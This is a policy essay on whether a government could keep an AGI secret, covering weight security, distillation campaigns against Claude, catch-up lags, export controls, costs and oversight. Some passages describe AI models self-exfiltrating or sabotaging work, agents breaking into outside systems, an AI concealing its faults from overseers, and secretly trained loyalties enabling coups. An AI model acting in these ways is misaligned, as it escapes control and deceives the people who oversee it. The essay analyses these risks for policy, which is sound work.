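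Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted a specification for the top level. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with techniques years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. In their design, researchers do most of their work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, where computers may run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on how much data can travel over the line out of each enclave keeps the weights inside even if the other defences fail. Larger amounts of data have to leave on encrypted drives, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

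Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government has the authority and counterintelligence needed for SL5, and that companies have little reason to pay for such protection because most of the benefit goes to society. If this is right, a state could guard an AGI better than the company that built it, which supports the controlled-AI scenario. But the state's own record is poor. RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

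### How close the developers are

Companies do not publish their security level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the task force behind the draft standard, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Some still kept weights on researchers' laptops. She also mentioned a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents on chip design from the company.

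In 2026, developers had not yet reached SL5, the top security level. As of March, the task force aimed to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The hardware was not ready either. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chip makers do not design their chips to resist physical attack.

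At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked five American AI companies for records of every known attempt to steal their model weights. According to Alper's French-language Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, few such thefts are publicly known. This is only weakly reassuring, because RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and several national security experts told it that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

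In the controlled-AI scenario, a government would need secure sites and suitable chips, which take years to prepare. If it started only when it recognised an AGI, it would be taking over weights that a company had guarded at SL3 or perhaps SL4, and it could not undo an earlier theft. To avoid this, it would have to begin construction long before the evidence for AGI was available. The informal approach described earlier could allow such an early start if somebody paid for the work.

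### The staff and the AI itself

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) applies RAND's security levels to a national project and concludes that it would need more security than AI research has ever had, including defences nobody has invented yet. Securing the buildings would be easier than staffing them, since American agencies already handle top-secret material in sealed, guarded rooms. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and a standard government background check can take months or years, so the project might be unable to clear many of the people it most wanted. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that top engineers would accept isolation and expects them to join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota.

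Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, replies that most of a developer's staff never need to read the full weights, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups. This is convincing for the weights but helps much less with the methods, because researchers who can work without the weights still know how the model was made. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, and at their highest levels they would restrict remote work, travel and ordinary communication. Thiergart thinks that dividing knowledge as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would slow research too much for a developer to stay competitive. A government that protected its methods this way could therefore lose its lead.

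Thiergart would also treat the models as possible insider threats that might copy themselves out or sabotage the work. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. This is evidence that containing the system itself is also an unsolved problem.

### What secrecy achieved in the Manhattan Project

The wartime atomic bomb programme is the usual model for a secret AGI project. The US government opened the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 on an isolated plateau in New Mexico. Scientists lived there with their families under assumed names or cover stories, censors read their letters, and the staff could not discuss their work at home. AI Frontiers puts the whole project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000.

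Soviet intelligence got into Los Alamos anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived there with the British team in August 1944. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was barely 19, offered his help to the Soviets that autumn. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before the Americans first tested one on 16 July. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949, though the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test.

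The design leaked before the first bomb was tested, but the American monopoly lasted another four years. Much of the delay came from producing the plutonium. Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build a reactor to turn it into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium. The reactor didn't start up until June 1948. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved the Soviets a year or two.

An AGI project would lack that protection. Stolen weights are the finished product, and a thief with suitable chips can use them the same day. Expertise is also far more widespread than in 1943, when a small circle of physicists understood the problem and the Allies employed many of them. Today several companies in both the United States and China employ people who can train a frontier model, and these companies might reproduce an AGI without stealing anything.

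Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. Few companies can make the best ones, and a thief needs many of them to run stolen weights at scale. The comparison is limited because companies around the world already own AI chips for ordinary business, whereas nobody had spare plutonium in 1945. The sites are also very large, as the uranium and plutonium plants were. A government therefore has few places to guard and can more easily find a rival's large project, but foreign spies can also see where to look.

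### Distillation

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has its own weights, but it behaves like the original on the kinds of task the prompts covered. AI Frontiers' description of it as a partial reconstruction of the original weights is therefore misleading.

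Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the prompts concerned programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

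Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. A single copying request looks harmless, so Anthropic searches for patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on one request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It attributed the campaigns to the developers using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

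Other American developers made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts against its Gemini models. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. On 8 September three American security agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China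 is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The evidence that large-scale copying took place is fairly strong, since several companies and agencies describe the same practice, but how much it helped is much less certain. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the China committee, found that much of China's apparent progress came from abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic says the progress depends "in significant part" on such abilities, but it has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation hides how well they work. The number of exchanges with a model doesn't show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, so either a small number of well-chosen answers helps a great deal or DeepSeek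 got most of its ability elsewhere, possibly from other American models.

Distillation is the easiest kind of copying for a government with an AGI to prevent, because it requires the model's answers, and the government can block outsiders from querying the system. The government would still need to guard the answers inside the project, and Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the things an SL5 site must protect. Closing the system also wouldn't stop rivals from using answers they may already have saved from earlier public models.

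Anything short of full closure gives much weaker protection. Chinese developers used resellers to get around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, and a rule based on nationality would have the same problem. A short list of trusted partners, like the one Commerce approved for Mythos 5 in June, is easier to watch, but a spy or a stolen password at any of them could still give a rival access. Adding users makes the system more useful to the government, but it also gives rivals more accounts to target.

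## How long a lead over rivals lasts

Even perfect security would not stop a rival from building an equivalent system with its own chips and researchers. The first developer to reach a capability usually spends the most to get there. Researchers then find ways to train an equally good model with less compute, rivals acquire more chips, and everyone knows it can be done. A technical lead is therefore likely to be temporary, and a government would want to know whether it will last months or years.

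### The catch-up formula

Suppose that training the government's system takes an amount of compute C, and that a rival has only C/G. Every year, better algorithms divide the compute needed for the same capability by a, and the rival multiplies its own compute by b. After t years the rival needs C/aᵗ and has (C/G)bᵗ. It catches up when the two are equal, which means (ab)ᵗ = G, or

t = ln G / (ln a + ln b)

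A tenfold gap (G = 10) is a realistic example. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The table shows how long such a gap takes to close.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (a) | Rival's compute stays constant (b = 1) | Rival's compute doubles every year (b = 2) |
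|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

Adding more compute than a rival has quickly diminishing returns, because the formula uses the logarithm of G. At a = 6 and b = 1, ten times the rival's compute gives a lead of 15 months, but a hundred times gives only 31.

A lead of t years means that the rival will take t years to match the system the government has today. By then the government will probably have a better one, and if both sides keep improving at the same pace, the rival may stay t years behind indefinitely. That would be some comfort to a government in an arms race, but much less to one that wants nobody else to have an AGI at all.

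### How fast the compute requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips would wait between 17 months and almost four years to reach the same score. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later improvements such as better fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning.

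*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. To separate the effect of algorithms from the effect of compute, the team compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in a generation share a training recipe but use different amounts of compute, so the comparison shows how much extra compute improves capability. The team attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. But they had only four models in each generation, and the three generations gave central estimates of 5, 4 and 20, with a full range of 1 to 50. At 50, the tenfold gap closes in seven months, while at 1 it never closes unless the rival gets more chips.

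The sixfold figure describes progress among the most capable models. A follower has an easier task, since it only has to match a level somebody else has reached and can use the most efficient method available by then. The highest rates in the table measure this catch-up progress and come from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The data run from 2023 to 2025 and include improvements made after pre-training. The median across the levels is a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year, while an average using the author's subjective weights gives about 60-fold.

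The author's own forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The tenfold gap would take more than three years to close at the low end of that interval and five months at the high end. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in an online exchange that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. The highest figures may be overestimates, though, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes a cheap model look more capable than it is.

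### What the formula leaves out

The factor a describes progress across the industry, but a rival benefits only from methods it knows. A government that kept its researchers' discoveries secret would slow the rival down, perhaps by a lot. Methods have spread quickly so far, even when developers published little. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several developers also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Part of this speed may come from a "four-minute mile" effect, in which competitors try harder once they know something is possible. A secret AGI would not have that effect until rivals learned that it existed.

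A rival also needs more than training compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so a developer that can afford the final run may not be able to afford the experiments needed to learn how to do it. The run itself might take three months, which would add substantially to the six or seven months the formula gives. The rival would also need enough chips to run its model at scale, as would someone who had stolen a model's weights.

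Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, which favours the side with more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale because they had too little data to test anything else.

Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold. A threefold saving would shorten the wait at a = 3 from 2.1 years to 1.1, but a follower could not distil a fully closed AGI.

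### The lags measured in 2026

Epoch AI also measures the lag directly, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model released so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

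The 5 per cent rule makes the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. For instance, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days later.

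These lags are shorter than the formula predicts at most rates in the table. With a tenfold gap in compute, a four-month lag implies that a times b is about 1,000, and a seven-month lag implies about 50. Better algorithms alone could explain the seven-month lag only at about MIRI's highest estimate of 60-fold a year, and even that rate is far too low to explain the four-month lag. Distillation and benchmark tuning may account for some of the difference, and a developer's total spending is a poor guide to the compute behind any one model. But the pattern appears in individual models too. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the training compute, though Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

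*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in cyberattack skills. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also tested whether models could plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. For most of 2025, it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

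In AISI's comparison, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched only models from before that spring's big advances. Two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

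The autumn figures are somewhat higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag was about seven months on a September test of visual reasoning, in which models interpreted photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The tests differ too much to show that the lag grew after May.

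The true lag may well be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Its evidence is limited, and part of the difference could come from some outside hosts running open models badly.

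Open-weight models are only a rough proxy for a rival state's models, because the state might keep its best one private. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The closest competitors of a leading American company are other American companies. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models of late 2025, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale. That gap is a little over four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 points a year. A government that took over one developer would therefore soon face domestic competitors with equivalent systems.

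### What a few months are worth

One way to express a lag is as a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Ho and colleagues, converting from benchmark scores, estimate that time horizons double every four to five months. If they double every four months, a rival four months behind would have half the leader's time horizon, such as four hours instead of eight. If the rival were seven months behind, the leader's time horizon would be more than three times as long.

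There is a good case that such a lead matters little. Companies and armies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so two countries whose models are a few months apart might put them to use at about the same time. The follower's model can also be good enough for much of the same work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), an industry analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A model behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Even a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb did not give the United States lasting control of nuclear weapons.

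A short lead still has some defensive value. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. This works only if defenders have access to those models, so a government that kept its system inside a sealed facility would have to do the repairs itself or share the results quickly.

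The argument that a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on progress speeding up. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden consider what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and improved their own software. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that this would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. If three years of progress took one year, a four-month lead would equal a year of progress at the earlier pace. If ten years of progress took one year, it would equal more than three.

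Those are estimates about a process that nobody has observed. The rival would also speed up when its own systems reached the same point, so the leader would have to do something lasting before then, such as disabling the rival's project or securing an agreement. But the capability gap during those months could be very large, which would give a government reason to care about a four-month lead that looks unimportant at today's pace.

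It would also have to notice the change soon enough. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, the method took two to three months to detect the change, which is at least half of a four-month lead. It also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. Officials inside the project might see earlier signs, such as the amount of research the AI systems were completing, but outsiders relying on published scores would not.

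### Chip export controls

Export controls on chips are a government's main way to slow a rival that is building its own system. In the formula, they hold down b and can increase G over time. Their effect depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, preventing a rival from doubling its compute each year lengthens a tenfold lead by about ten months. If the requirement falls 16-fold a year, the gain is two months, and at 60-fold it is one month.

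The formula probably understates the benefit. A developer with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments, so it discovers fewer methods of its own, and it can run fewer copies of the finished model. The earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed even more than better algorithms to the progress of language models since 2012.

The United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it has changed the details several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy on chips of roughly the class of Nvidia's H200, a powerful product but no longer Nvidia's best. It began to consider licence applications for these chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Changes like this make any forecast of the American lead uncertain, because officials can change export rules faster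 than engineers can build a factory.

Epoch AI wrote in April that export controls and weak domestic chip production were still holding Chinese developers back. It thought the gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years, partly because American companies were building enormous data centres. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening. Epoch was much less sure about the longer run, when China may learn to make competitive chips, as Reinsch's argument about foreign alternatives would suggest.

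Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services abroad. The remote-access bill that the House passed in January 2026 addresses renting, but smuggling is a problem of enforcement. Chip controls work best when they are in place years in advance, since an order issued on the day officials recognise an AGI would not remove chips the rival already owned. Unlike most of the scenario, these controls do not require a clean threshold, because a government can restrict chips without deciding which model counts as an AGI.

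### Leads that nobody can see

All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading developers do not always release their best models, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. If a company used a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model matched it four months after that, the full lag would be seven months.

A government that kept its AGI secret would make the problem much worse. Public rankings would stop at the last model it had allowed companies to release, so rivals would seem to be closing in on the frontier even if the secret system was far ahead. Rivals can hide their progress too. Epoch notes that Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, has shown signs of moving towards closed ones. If the best Chinese models also became secret, Washington would have to estimate its lead from intelligence reports,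 chip purchases and electricity use. The CIA's estimate of when the Soviets would first test a bomb was wrong by nearly four years, which is longer than any lead in the table above.

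## What a closed AGI would be worth to a government

A government that kept an AGI secret would probably have it to itself for months, or at best a few years. Its gains in that time would depend on how many people could use the system. An AGI is easiest to guard when only a few officials and engineers can query it. But most of the economic value of a general technology comes from the many firms and workers who find uses for it, and they wouldn't have access to a system guarded this way.

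### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments care too much about which country invents a technology and too little about which country puts it to use. In his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he distinguishes the ability to produce breakthroughs from the capacity for diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy or an army. The two usually go together, because the inventor has a head start in adoption. When they diverge, he argues, diffusion is the better guide to long-run growth. Analysts who counted Soviet breakthroughs after the Second World War, for instance, overestimated the country's technological strength.

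*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses his other historical cases. German chemists led the world in the late nineteenth century, but American industry spread machine tools and basic chemical processes much more widely and gained more from them. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers faster and had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding credits training systems that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the new technology to their own industries.

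His argument implies that a country that keeps its AGI closed could lose the economic race. Suppose the United States kept an AGI secret for three years, while China built an equivalent after seven months, its average lag since 2023, and sold it to everyone. Chinese firms would have 29 months of practice with it before American firms could start, and until then the Americans would have only older models to learn on.

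Drezner objects that general technologies take decades to raise productivity, which is too long for politicians to plan around. If adoption takes twenty years, delaying it by a year to keep the technology secret matters little. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If an AGI could do the work of the engineers who normally adapt a technology, a country might need far fewer of them, and Ding's emphasis on training would matter less. Ding's reply does not address this question. Even so, an AGI could speed up its own adoption only where its owner allowed people to use it.

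When Ding testified in 2023, he thought Chinese language models trailed by years. The measured lag is now months, but this smaller gap makes his main point more important, because two countries with similar models will differ mostly in how well they use them.

### What a sealed facility could produce

Ding concedes that his argument applies less to military power, and a closed project has more to offer there. Cyberattack is probably the military use that best suits such a project. A small team with a model that finds software flaws can exploit those flaws in foreign networks without telling anyone, and secrecy helps because a flaw loses its value once the victim repairs it.

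AI research also needs few outside users. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that automated AI research could compress a decade of progress into a year. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the first country to have such a system would gain an expanding lead in both offence and defence. A government in that position could forgo sales of its current system, because the next one would be worth much more than the lost revenue. Davidson and Houlden, though, put the chance of a speed-up that large at only about 20 per cent.

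Weapons are a harder case. An AGI might design a better drone in secret, but the government would still need factories to build it and soldiers who know how to use it. Ding notes that an army can field an advanced system first and still be slow to adopt it across its units. The designers would also want feedback from those units, so more people would learn about the project.

The American atomic monopoly gives some idea of what exclusive possession of AGI would be worth. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), the bomb brought the United States unparalleled international influence between 1945 and 1949, and then an arms race that brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. A secret AGI would give less influence than the bomb did, since a government can't intimidate rivals with a weapon they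 don't know about. If rivals find out, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to threaten sabotage before they accept defeat. Rivals will also risk more to stop a closed AGI if they expect it to be more decisive.

### Who would pay

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026. The total was a little over $640 billion in January and had risen to $720–740 billion by October, most of it for data centres and their equipment.

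Congress had not settled the defence budget for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026. The Senate bill was worth nearly $1.1 trillion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*) and the House bill $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*), while the administration wanted about $1.45 trillion. The four companies' spending equals between half and three-quarters of the American defence budget, depending on which of these figures one uses.

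According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about a sixteenth of what the companies planned to spend. The request put that money in a separate $350 billion package, which Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described in December as apparently at a dead end.

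The comparison exaggerates what a national project would cost, because the companies' data centres also run search engines, online shops and ordinary cloud services, and a government that wanted one AGI would not have to duplicate all of those services. But it would have to keep paying to replace equipment. Google expects its servers and networking equipment, which account for about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure, to last six years, and a government that wanted to stay ahead would probably have to replace its chips sooner.

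If the state banned the sale of the best models, private money would probably not disappear at once. The companies could use their finished data centres for advertising, retail and older AI products, which would still earn money. The next round of building would be harder to fund. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts the four companies' investment in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, against $498 billion in cash from their operations. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after investment. They are increasingly relying on borrowing. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, the four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and Bank of America forecast capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available for it.

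Lenders and shareholders supply this money because they expect sales. Amazon told them that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and Meta said its Muse models would become profitable once they had enough revenue. Investors were nervous even before any ban was expected, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 per cent the day after its third-quarter results. A ban would remove much of the reason to finance the next generation of chips, just when a government trying to keep its lead would need them most. Somebody would also have to honour existing contracts, and Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

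The government could replace the lost investment with taxes or its own borrowing. Replacing even a tenth of it would cost more than $70 billion a year. Congress could afford that in an emergency, but it would have to vote for it, and officials would have trouble explaining why they needed the money while keeping the project secret.

### Private funding with tiered access

A less expensive arrangement would leave companies in charge of building and selling models and restrict only the newest ones. Government staff would get the best system first, then vetted partners, while the public would get an older or more heavily guarded version. Anthropic sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in two tiers before the June 2026 order.

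A government could hold each model back only as long as the public version remained at least as good as anything customers could buy elsewhere. With Chinese models about seven months behind on average, Washington could perhaps delay each American release by six months before foreign buyers had a better alternative. It would have to delay every American developer equally, because the leading ones are so close in capability that customers would otherwise switch suppliers. The government would then always have the best model, but would lose exclusive use of each one within months.

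Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more centralised version in its research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would do only the pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Licence fees could cover part of the cost. Forethought has also discussed an "Intelsat model", named after the international consortium that ran communications satellites from the 1960s, in which the project treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

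These arrangements keep money coming in, but the government loses tight control, since every partner and customer is another opening for theft or distillation. The officials who choose the partners also decide which companies prosper. Forethought points out that a single project would share access because policy required it, whereas competing companies have to sell to survive. A later government could change that policy.

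### Too few people to check the decisions

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He estimates that companies already take three to nine months to announce a new frontier capability, and he expects the builders of an AGI to wait longer while they use it to build something more powerful. A few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on.

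Their decisions would include whether the AI should obey the company or the White House if the two disagreed, and whether to retrain a system that told its owners something politically inconvenient. Kokotajlo worries most about an AI that hides its own faults. Engineers can learn from a rocket that explodes and try again, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that is more capable than its overseers and works to conceal a problem. He thinks hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few such failures.

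He doubts the President would be an effective check. The project's leaders would have good reason to bring the President in early, because he would then be likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. The President would lack the expertise to judge the safety case himself and would hesitate to consult many outsiders, because each one might leak.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that Beijing will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

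He would still guard the weights, but he wants developers to publish what their internal models can do, explain publicly why they think the work is safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the system. It would also create ten thousand accounts that a spy could try to take over. A developer can watch vetted researchers more closely than anonymous customers, but DeepSeek needed only about 150,000 exchanges for the copying that Anthropic reported. Hastings-Woodhouse's civilian board would be much safer from spies and would provide an outside vote, though it could not do the research of ten thousand people.

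### The risk of a coup

Even if the system worked as intended, its owners might misuse it, a danger Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have normally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because too many refused. AI systems that could do those jobs would make such refusals matter less.

A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside the project could also train a secret loyalty into a model, which would stay hidden until the armed forces and the government relied on it. A handful of people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and weapons design. A closed national project creates that exclusive access by design and leaves fewer outside experts who might detect a secret loyalty.

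Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share the most powerful capabilities so that none has a monopoly. A state could do some of this without opening the system to the public, for example by giving Congress and the courts their own copy of the AI and their own inspectors with security clearances. Those inspectors would need much deeper access than a security officer would want to grant.

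The owners' power would depend on how quickly the technology improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project would become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. It also allows that not much might happen, because bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The lags measured in 2026 fit the second possibility better, but AI research was not yet fully automated then.

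### One project or several

Supporters of centralisation reply that several competing projects are dangerous too. Companies that fear losing to each other have a reason to skip safety work, and each company adds another place from which weights can leak and another chance that somebody builds an AI nobody can control. If, for illustration, five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of building such an AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent. Centralisation would reduce that risk only if the single project's own risk stayed below 23 per cent, which it might not if the project were rushed and secretive.

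Aschenbrenner adds that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the greatest danger is a close race in which both sides abandon caution. A merged American project that pooled everyone's chips might have a comfortable lead.

Forethought is not convinced that a single Western project would be safer. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights, and a project that politicians had founded to beat China would be difficult to pause even when it was ahead. Regulation could also reduce racing between Western companies without merging them, and competitors sometimes push each other to be safer, for instance by examining each other's systems. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would attract more serious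 attacks.

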